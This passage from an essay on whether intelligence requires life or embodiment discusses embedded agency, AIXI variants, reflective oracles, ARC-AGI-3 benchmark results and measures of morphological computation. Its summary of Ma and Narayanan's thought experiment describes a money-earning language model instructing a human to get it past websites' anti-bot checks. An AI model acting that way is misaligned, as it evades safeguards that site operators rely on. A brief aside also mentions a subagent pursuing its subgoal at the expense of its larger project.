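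Jaeger's example of the bacterium is an awkward one for this account. *E. coli* responds to the chemicals its receptors detect, but natural selection shaped those receptors over many generations, and no individual cell chose them. Training also shapes which features of the data a neural network responds to, so it isn't obvious why evolution solves the problem of relevance and training does not. Jaeger answers that people supply a network's data and target, while a cell's goal is its own existence. That difference may be real, but it comes from the argument about mattering, so the problem of relevance gives that argument little independent support.

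Jaeger also wrote in 2023 that there had been very little progress since 1956 on common sense, ambiguity and self-chosen goals, but language models now often interpret vague requests correctly. Jaeger calls the whole field "algorithmic mimicry", arguing that nothing is relevant to a system with no stake in the outcome. This position is consistent, but better performance alone could never count as evidence against it.

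Others hope to keep the biological view of intelligence without abandoning computation. A review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper's argument covers only classical computation, and suggests that other ways of processing information might solve the problem. In *Closing the Loop*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) are developing a "computational enactivism" that would include a form of closure.

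### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the heat melts more wax. If any of this stops, the flame goes out. The flame is precarious and sustains itself, but few people would say that anything matters to it. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) argues that hurricanes and sand dunes are also precarious and also form themselves into distinct individuals. On that view, life is an extreme case of something found elsewhere in nature.

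Jaeger and colleagues reply that such processes do not manufacture themselves. A candle flame produces heat, but it does not make its wax or wick. Terrence Deacon points to regulation as another difference. A self-organising process tends to settle at a rate where what it takes in balances what it dissipates. To regulate itself, it would also have to alter its own constraints as conditions changed, but a flame does nothing to shield itself from a draught.

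Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, add that a living system is differentiated as well as closed, meaning that its parts help keep it going in different ways. A heart can fail at its job while the lungs still do theirs. A hurricane has several levels of structure, but people don't assign jobs to its parts.

These replies exclude the flame, but the first step of the argument then has to require self-manufacture and regulation as well as precariousness. Both added requirements can be met to different degrees. Human beings can't make their own vitamin C, and a robot that replaced its worn parts would make some of itself, though much less than a cell does. Bruiger notes that an animal's cells also maintain themselves, while the parts of a self-repairing machine might not. Having self-maintaining parts can't be a general requirement, though,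 because a bacterium is a single cell and has no smaller living parts.

### Selection without caring

Bacteria swim towards food because those that did so in the past left more descendants than those that did not. This explanation does not assume that food matters to any of them. Weber and Varela (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that an organism's purposes are real and arise from the process by which it establishes itself as an individual. They contrast this with the custom, since Immanuel Kant, of treating purposes as something the observer adds. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends a view similar to theirs by allowing for more than one kind of cause, so that purposes and mechanisms can belong to the same causal network.

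Philosophers of biology have had a related dispute about what gives an organ its function. On the historical account, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this explains why animals have hearts today. Mossio and colleagues look instead to the living animal, whose heart pumps blood and so maintains the body that maintains the heart. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, also separate the question of how an organism is organised from how its parts came to be there. The accounts differ over an imaginary animal that came together by chance yesterday. It has no ancestors, so its heart has no function on the historical account, even though the animal would die if its heart stopped.

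The organisational account therefore gives a standard for whether a heart works well or badly that doesn't depend on history or an observer's wishes, but it doesn't show that the animal cares. Jaeger says that the basic agency of organisms requires no cognition or intention, so something can "matter" to a bacterium only by helping or harming its continued existence, as drought matters to a tree. The account needs a further argument to show that a system wants something and works out how to get it. Barrett finds that Weber and Varela left the nature of value ambiguous, and that later work on adaptivity clarified other points but not this one.

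### One family of examples

Until people built computers, everything that anyone had called intelligent was alive. But all known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so millions of species amount to one example when judging whether intelligence requires life. All organisms also contain nucleic acids, but few people would conclude that intelligence requires nucleic acids.

A defender can reply that the numbered argument gives a reason why intelligence needs self-maintenance, whereas nobody has a comparable argument for nucleic acids. This reply is fair if the argument's first step is true. But much of the evidence for that step is that the motives we know of arose in living things, so it relies on the same kind of examples again.

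The reply also allows for artificial life, since it concerns how a system is organised, not what it is made of. Jaeger expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. He argues that software spends no energy on persisting, and that people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. But the computer that runs the software uses energy and can break down or lose power. What the software does can also damage the computer, so an agent's calculations are physical events in the same world as its actions, even if the agent is not alive.

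## The view that an agent must be modelled as part of the world that runs it

A running program uses electricity, takes time and depends on a machine that someone can unplug. The standard agent and environment loop leaves these facts out because it puts the agent's calculations outside the environment. Some AI theorists think this is why embodied feedback, self-rewriting and survival motivation, which all involve physical effects on the agent, are so hard to describe. The proposed remedy is a theory of embedded agents, which are part of their environment, are made of the same material and can change when it does.

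Unlike the biological view, this one covers agents that aren't alive and don't make their own parts. A chess program running on a laptop, for example, is part of the world, and coffee spilled on the laptop could change its next move.

Much theoretical work still uses the older framework. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a relative of AIXI that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment first, but keeps the agent and the environment separate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, although AIXI is uncomputable.

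### Obstacles for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. Nothing in the game can change him, so he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei.

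Emmy, the example agent in Demski and Garrabrant's paper, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no fixed channels for seeing and acting, and she is smaller than her world. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call their paper an informal survey of the obstacles this creates, and they don't offer a finished theory of such an agent.

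Emmy's size is one obstacle. AIXI can consider every computable environment, but Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, because it would have to include one of Emmy herself. If the true world is missing from her list of possibilities, she can still predict nearly as well as the best predictor on the list, but her beliefs may swing back and forth forever and her estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong.

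When an agent is part of the world, its beliefs can affect the things they are about. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map will be wrong.

Being made of parts creates further problems for Emmy. If she can improve herself, she has to trust a later version of herself without knowing exactly what it will do, and attempts to prove that this trust is justified run into problems of logic. She may also set up a part of herself to handle a subgoal, such as raising money for a larger project, and find that it pursues money at the project's expense.

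### The five-and-ten problem

Even an easy choice can be hard to formalise for an agent that knows too much about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and the 10 if it finds none in the time available.

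One would expect the agent to take the 10. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. If a proof of P exists, an agent with enough time finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. Logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
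4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a logical system of this kind can prove "a proof of P would make P true", it can also prove P.

P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

Probabilities don't solve the problem. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A), so if the agent is certain that it won't do A, the formula gives 0/0. Making the agent occasionally act at random would give it some experience of every action, but a random action can have different results from the same action done regularly. For example, an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not foresee a security guard's single random theft, but would refuse to hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

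People take the $10 without difficulty, so some way of choosing must work for agents inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant complain that nobody has written it down. Their example concerns an agent that reasons about its complete program by formal proof, so it shows that one way of formalising choice fails, but other ways may succeed.

### Putting the agent into the world step by step

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring define a measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their world. They build it in stages from Legg and Hutter's measure.

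In the standard framework, let h be the history so far and ρ the rule for the environment, which here stands for the best available beliefs about the world. Let u be a utility between 0 and 1 that scores the history, and let γ be the weight given to the current step, with the weights over all steps adding up to 1. The value of a policy π is then

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_o ρ(o | hao's past) [γ·u(hao) + V(π, hao)]

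where "hao's past" means the history h followed by the action a. In words, one takes every action and every observation that might follow, adds the utility of this step to the value of everything after it, and averages by probability. The same π appears on both sides, because nothing ever replaces the policy.

**A policy that outputs its own successor.** At each step the policy now produces an action a and a new policy π′, which takes over at the next step:

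V(π, h) = Σ_(a, π′) π(a, π′ | last observation) Σ_o ρ(o | h, a) [γ·u(hao) + V(π′, hao)]

Self-rewriting now has its own symbol, π′, which stands for the policy that replaces the current one. The policy receives only the latest observation, so it must write anything it needs to remember into π′. Orseau and Ring also limit the policy's memory and the number of computation steps it may use each turn. Without such limits, they point out, AIXI would compute forever and never act. But the world still can't read or damage the policy, and only the policy decides what replaces it.

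**A world that can overwrite the successor.** In the next stage the policy only proposes a successor π′, and the world determines the actual one, π″:

V(π, h) = Σ_π′ π(π′) Σ_π″ ρ(π″ | h, π, π′) [γ·u(hππ′π″) + V(π″, hππ′)]

The history h now records earlier policies and proposals. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary because the world can read the agent's memory and write to it directly.

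This solves the problem of the button that scrambles an agent's program. Because ρ now receives the agent's code, a single rule such as "flip every tenth bit" applies to every agent. An agent can also predict that its human owners will give it better software or new sensors.

An environment with access to an agent's code can reward that agent less than others. Orseau and Ring describe, for any agent, an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

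**A world that computes the agent.** In the previous stage, a separate machine with unlimited power still works out what the policy proposes. Orseau and Ring finally remove that machine and let the world do the computing:

V(h) = Σ_π ρ(π | h) [γ·u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

Here h is the sequence of the agent's past states, and π is its next state. The best agent is the starting program π₁, of at most *l* bits, with the highest V(π₁). Without the length limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. A separate limit on computing time is no longer needed, since the world determines how much computation happens. The agent's behaviour can now also affect the computer that runs it, for better or worse.

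### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the last equation with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a small block of squares in the grid, and the squares around it can start in any state. Some of the agent's squares form a pattern called its "heart", which passing gliders can destroy. Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 once it is gone.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the equation ranks starting programs. It covers 100 steps, each with a weight γ of 1/100, and allows three kinds of surroundings. The table shows how many steps the heart survives under each of three designs.

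| Surroundings | Probability | Heart alone | Heart with a fixed barrier | Heart with a moving barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gliders | 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Glider from the upper left | 1/4 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| Glider from the upper right | 1/4 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Value V | | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The fixed barrier stops gliders from the upper left only. The moving barrier stops both kinds, but its machinery eventually collides with the heart, so it lasts 90 steps even when there are no gliders. The standard framework would leave out this drawback, because in it an agent's calculations can't damage the agent. If the moving barrier needed more than *l* bits, the fixed barrier would be the best design available.

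This one equation includes all three faculties. The pattern changes the squares around it, and those squares change the pattern in a way that depends on the pattern's shape, which is embodied feedback. The squares that move the barrier are also part of the agent's program, so the agent rewrites itself when they change. The equation represents survival with u, which is 1 only while the heart exists.

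The equation describes survival better than it describes the motive to survive. Utility is part of the definition of V, and Orseau and Ring note that the best starting program need not represent it. A fixed barrier can protect the heart without having a goal. In the Game of Life, a square of four lit cells never changes unless something disturbs it. If that square were the heart and the rest of the grid were empty, it would get the highest possible score by doing nothing. Orseau and Ring expect intelligent behaviour only where threats are varied and *l* is large enough for a complicated agent. In such a world a high score might require learning, but the equation doesn't specify which patterns would learn or how.

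### Losing track of the agent

After the first step, the final equation doesn't separate the agent from its surroundings. The starting program π₁ is a definite set of squares, but the heart may drift away from them, and other patterns may merge with it. Orseau and Ring accept that the later states are just whatever part of the world u depends on. That part could even be the whole grid. If utility were the total number of lit squares, no particular pattern would have to last.

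They regard this as an advantage because it lets them ask formally which part of the computation is the agent and what it means for an agent to die, though the equation doesn't answer either question. They also admit that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backwards from Russell's bounded optimality, since hiding the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. Solving the equation would also require knowing much more about ρ, which in practice means knowing much more about the universe.

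Demski and Garrabrant object that choosing the best π₁ still assumes a designer who considers the world from outside and places an agent in it. Emmy has no such designer. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that the final version may capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

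The objection has some force. The equation is a formal description, since two people who agreed on ρ, u, γ and *l* would agree on what it means, but nearly all its content is in those four choices. Explaining how an embedded agent could learn about its world requires stronger assumptions.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter examine a much smaller change to AIXI, which Hutter himself devised. AIXI looks for simple programs that explain its percepts (the observations and rewards it receives), but not for programs that explain its own actions. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats actions and percepts as one sequence

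a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ …

where e is a percept, and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. A program gains weight if it predicts well, whether it was predicting a percept or an action. The agent's own behaviour therefore becomes evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this idea would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test it on a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern almost at once.

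They show that joint AIXI may never learn the echo world if an adversary chooses the actions. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct echo is below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps. The probability it gives to a whole run of correct echoes can also fall towards zero. For AIXI, that probability never falls below a fixed positive amount, because the echo world is one of its hypotheses and AIXI doesn't reweight its hypotheses based on which actions it takes.

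No computer program could produce these harmful sequences. Wyeth and Hutter still consider them because joint AIXI isn't computable either, so its own actions may not follow any pattern its hypotheses include.

A small change to joint AIXI's probabilities, called normalisation, restores learning in many worlds. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the next digit being 1 or 0 can add up to less than 1. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the remaining 0.2 is the weight of programs that produce no next digit. Normalising divides both numbers by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictions converge on the truth in any deterministic world where the interaction continues forever and a program can compute each percept from the history. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions.

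Nobody yet knows whether the uncorrected version of Joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary worlds, since it might never choose the harmful actions when it acts for itself. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to worlds with an element of chance, but they haven't proved that it doesn't. They would also like a guarantee that the agent learns quickly, because its predictions could become accurate too late to be useful.

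### Reflective oracles

AIXI has trouble with other agents like itself for a related reason. It only considers environments that a program can simulate, at least approximately, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. It therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain another AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy to the list doesn't work. If one agent adds a second agent's policy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its own best policy. The second agent's list is then out of date, and correcting it changes the second agent's policy too. Similarly, if two ordinary programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes.

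In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but it can't determine this for machines that have the same oracle. That requires a stronger oracle, and the same limit applies to machines that have the stronger one. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a *reflective* oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. For example, a machine can query it on whether the probability that machine M outputs 1 is greater than p.

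This seems like it should lead to a contradiction. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

Letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p avoids the problem. It then answers yes half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that an oracle can answer every such question consistently.

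An agent with a reflective oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its possible worlds. The oracle is not computable, but later work found one that is limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that approach its answers, with no indication of how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because it is easier to approximate in this sense than the original is known to be. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same mathematics to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

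### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, extends this idea to an agent that considers possible "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Given its beliefs B and the history h, the agent predicts its own next action a with B(a | h) and the percept e that follows with B(e | h, a). It updates its beliefs about the universe after each of its own actions and each percept.

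This changes how such an agent behaves towards others like it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both score 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player 0. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, defecting always scores higher. But an embedded agent may have evidence that the other player runs a similar program. If it thinks they are 90% likely to choose alike, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

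Some people reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, the agent should still defect. Meulemans and his colleagues reply that an agent inside the world shouldn't ignore what its choice reveals about similar agents.

They make the self-predictions consistent by using either a reflective oracle or a new kind of oracle that they introduce. The new oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictive model, in which every hypothesis may use that same model. They prove that such a model exists and that a universe containing these agents is among the agents' own hypotheses, so the agents' predictions approach the truth over time. The new oracle stays closer to AIXI's original method of prediction because it ignores programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective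 oracle can assign their probability arbitrarily. But all agents that use the new oracle must start with the same beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead at a time.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. Embedded agents may be even more vulnerable than AIXI to the dogmatic beliefs Leike and Hutter described, because they can treat their own departure from a policy as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

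The agents also have unlimited computation, and their planning, like AIXI's, uses no energy and never runs out of time. They have no body to maintain, so they don't need food, power or repairs to keep going, though an agent may end if its universe does. When the fully optimal version plans, it replaces its prediction B(a | h) with the policy it is considering and assumes it will carry that policy out. If an injury stopped it from doing so, the plan would not show this as a change to the policy.

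Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory requiring unlimited computation may still explain something about smaller systems, but they worry that an agent large enough to consider every possible world never faces the problems of an agent smaller than its world. Meulemans and his colleagues acknowledge that any practical version of their model would probably lose the guarantee that the true universe is among its hypotheses, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Their agents must also all share one oracle, which makes the agents' predictions of one another consistent in advance. How such an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals remains an open problem.

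## Whether feedback needs a body, and where an agent ends

An agent can act on its world and observe the results without having a body, as a chess program or a language model that browses websites does. If this kind of interaction can produce everything that intelligence needs, a formal description can leave out the physics of bodies, which is much of what makes walking robots hard to model. Otherwise, the description has to include the body and define where the body ends and the rest of the world begins.

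### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that interaction is enough as long as the agent's symbols are grounded, meaning consistently tied to things outside themselves. A program's "disk full" message is grounded if it appears only when the disk can't store more data. They use "embodiment" to mean spatial presence in the physical world. A program needs a computer to run on, but they don't count it as embodied, because it would produce the same results on a different machine.

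They go through five well-known definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and conclude that a system with four properties would satisfy all of them:

- **Motivation.** The agent has to prefer some states of the world to others. Symbols alone come in no order of merit, so the preference needs grounding, but a person's request can supply it.
- **Prediction.** Language models predict text very well, and Ma and Narayanan think this requires neither grounding nor a body.
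- **Understanding of causes.** The agent learns what its actions change by acting and observing. Its surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they needn't be physical.
- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to move towards the good ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

They conclude that intelligence doesn't need a body, because none of the four does. They treat survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal among others, and think a hard enough digital goal could replace it.

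Showing that each property can exist without a body doesn't show that one bodiless agent could have all four to a high degree. Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap with a thought experiment. A language model on a server has to earn a certain sum of money online. It keeps files as a memory, writes its own tools, tries several kinds of work and expands whichever pays best. A cooperative human follows its instructions exactly, transferring the money and getting the model past the checks that websites use to keep out bots. The story is plausible, but the agent relies on the human's body whenever it needs one. Ma and Narayanan also assume that energy and computing power cost almost nothing, which removes the pressures that, on the biological view, give rise to motives.

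Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, propose the opposite hypothesis after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They suggest that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. One of their reasons is that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. These agents are all related, so they are weak evidence about machines. Another is that an agent that explores its surroundings, and is open to being changed by them, would acquire rewards and punishments that mean something to it. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make the narrower claim that embodiment is one of four ingredients that, together with language, explain achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories. They think chatbots now fall short mainly in embodiment and, apparently, awareness.

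Part of the disagreement is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has sensors, actuators and a body with physical constraints, so a simulated robot dog qualifies. The real dispute is about agents like the money-earner, which gets feedback but has no shape or weight. Ma and Narayanan claim only that intelligence without a body is possible. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich digital world is hard to build, and they allow that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for physical things.

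### Kittens and machines in pairs

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate seeing from moving. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until then, and put each pair in a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. A bar connected it to a small gondola, which carried the other kitten through the same turns. Both saw much the same movement of the stripes, but only the walking kitten caused it.

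After about thirty hours of this, the walkers put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a drop visible under one half. The passengers did neither reliably, but they recovered after two days of moving freely in a lighted room.

Both kittens had bodies, so the experiment compares two histories of feedback, not having a body with lacking one. It suggests that seeing the right things isn't enough to learn to guide movement by sight. But Richard Walk and his colleagues later reported that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to avoid the cliff if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars on a track. Held and Hein's passive kittens may therefore have failed to learn because they were bored.

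Machine-learning researchers have used the same experimental design without bodies. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney trained pairs of neural networks with the same architecture on Atari video games. One network chose the moves. The other received the same screens, moves and scores and learned from them by the same rule. When the passive network then played for itself, it usually did far worse than the active one. A network can come to overrate a move that it has rarely seen. The active network can correct this error by trying the move, but the passive one learns only from the active network's moves, which may seldom include it. Something like the kittens' result can therefore occur without a body, when a learner lacks control over its own experience. This supports Ma and Narayanan.

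In a newer comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained copies of one language model either to imitate correct answers or to try answers and be rewarded for success. In one task the model navigated city streets from written descriptions. It gave its moves as compass directions during training, but had to use left and right in the test. The starting model got about 81% of steps right under the new rule. Further trial and error raised this to about 92%, while further imitation reduced it to about 1%. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of training differ, but the comparison is less controlled than the one between the paired networks, because the copies also saw different data.

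None of these experiments varies the body itself. A direct test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of interaction, one through a body with weight, delay and touch and the other through plain text. Both copies would then attempt problems that require neither form of interaction.

### People who have never moved much

Some people have had very little bodily movement since birth or infancy. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never walk. In a 2002 study, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average score on reasoning puzzles was about 110, compared with 104 for healthy children. In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood complicated English. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people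 born without arms, or with very short ones, could perceive and interpret other people's hand movements normally.

These cases make it hard to argue that understanding something always requires practice with the matching part of the body. But all these people could see, hear, feel hunger and get others to do things for them, so they had feedback even where their own limbs supplied little of it. The cases therefore don't show minds without bodies. A small amount of movement in infancy may also be enough for this kind of understanding.

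### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, tests interaction while removing nearly everything bodily. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Without instructions, the player has to discover by acting what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The grid doesn't change while the player thinks, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

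The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the number a fairly good human needed on a first attempt. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all.

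When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the games that the foundation uses to test commercial systems. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the workings of each game as logical rules and developed a shorthand for keeping track of them.

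Interaction helps a system only as far as the system can keep and use the information it gains. The two September scores differ mostly because of what the model could carry over from turn to turn. The standard software passed on only the notes Astra saved, while the other set-up preserved Astra's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the easier public games, though the foundation has not verified this. They had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened and plan with it.

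These results show that a program without a body can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. They don't rule out a contribution from bodies, because the designers left out force, balance and time pressure, which are the things a body is good at handling. The games also rely on ideas such as solid objects, gravity and bouncing. People may learn these through their bodies in childhood, and models may then pick them up from people's writing and drawings.

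*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text to test how much of the difficulty comes from sight and spatial sense. In these versions, people lost their usual advantage in the number of steps, which suggests that part of the human lead came from the visual form of the originals. But five games are few, and the rewriting changed some of the puzzles. The foundation has contrary evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it ran inside hand-designed software, so it could evidently read that grid well enough.

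Skill at these games doesn't guarantee skill at controlling a body. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Astra scored only 29.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, better than most systems built to control robots, according to company claims reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If the claims hold up, a general-purpose model can acquire a good deal of physical skill without having had a body, at least with simulated arms.

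### Measuring what the body contributes

Even if a body isn't necessary, it may do part of the work, and a formal description should be able to state how much. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, propose a way of measuring this. Let W be the state of the world now, A the controller's action and W′ the state of the world a moment later. "World" here means everything physical, including the body. Their measure is

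MC = I(W′; W | A) / log₂ N

I(W′; W | A) is the information, in bits, that the present state gives about the next one to somebody who already knows the action. N is the number of possible states, and dividing by its logarithm makes the highest score 1. If the action alone determines what happens next, the score is 0. They also offer an alternative, which starts from 1 and subtracts whatever the action adds for somebody who already knows the state:

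MC* = 1 − I(W′; A | W) / log₂ N

A one-bit world is enough to show how the two behave. Suppose the world is a lamp that is on half the time, and the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to send it a 1 or a 0.

| What the lamp does next | MC | MC* |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it was, whatever the signal | 1 | 1 |
| Goes on for 1 and off for 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes on or off at random | 0 | 1 |
| Obeys a signal that matches its present state, otherwise acts at random | 0.31 | 0.69 |
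| Switches over for 1, stays as it was for 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, if the signal is 1, a lamp that was on stays on and a lamp that was off comes on half the time, so the lamp ends up on with probability 3/4. Somebody who knows only the signal therefore has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the result. Also knowing the lamp's earlier state reduces this to an average of 0.5 bits, because the result is then certain half the time and has one bit of uncertainty the other half. The difference is 0.31 bits. A signal of 0 gives the same difference, with on and off exchanged.

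In the last row, MC attributes the lamp's next state entirely to the world, although the lamp's earlier state doesn't help predict the next one unless the signal is also known. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) addresses this by splitting MC into information that the world state carries alone and information that it carries only in combination with the action. For this lamp, all the information is of the second kind.

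A stone rolling along a smooth, level track, to the left or right with equal probability, gets a perfect score on both measures. It has no controller, so A never varies, and its direction now gives its direction a moment later, which is one bit of information. This isn't a mistake in the formula, since Zahedi and Ay say they are not measuring how complex or how good a behaviour is. An unpowered walking machine would score well for the same reason as the stone. A high score is therefore no sign of intelligence. This kind of measure is more useful for comparing bodies that do the same thing, as *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) does for simulated muscles and electric motors.

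Zahedi and Ay tested sensor-based versions of both measures on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep turning at a steady speed. When the controller corrected only large errors, it had nothing to correct after about two seconds, and momentum kept the pendulum turning. MC was about 0.54, its highest value in the experiment, and MC* was close to 1. When the controller used a perfect sensor and corrected the speed a hundred times a second, MC fell nearly to 0, as expected, but MC* stayed close to 1.

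The measures disagree because a controller with a perfect sensor and a fixed rule always does the same thing in the same state, so nobody can tell from a recording whether the state or the action produced what followed. An experimenter could separate the two effects by occasionally overriding the controller.

Overriding the controller requires knowing which part it is. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors wired straight to its two motors, so that it steers towards a lamp or away from it. MC for this cart is 0 and MC* is 1, and Zahedi and Ay think either value is defensible. The body contributes little if the wires count as a controller, but it does everything if they are so simple that they count as part of the body. So one has to decide where the controller ends before measuring what the body does. Even then, W includes both the body and its surroundings,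 so the measure can't distinguish the effect of a springy leg from that of a springy floor.

### Markov blankets

One might hope to discover the boundary instead of choosing it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

In a simple thermostat, the weather affects the room's temperature, which bends a metal strip that works a switch. (This ignores the heater's later effect on the room.) Suppose it is cold outside half the time, the room matches the weather 90% of the time, the strip matches the room 90% of the time, and the switch always follows the strip. Learning that it is cold outside then raises the probability that the switch is on from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But someone who can see the strip learns nothing more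 about the switch from the weather, so the strip is a blanket between the weather and the switch.

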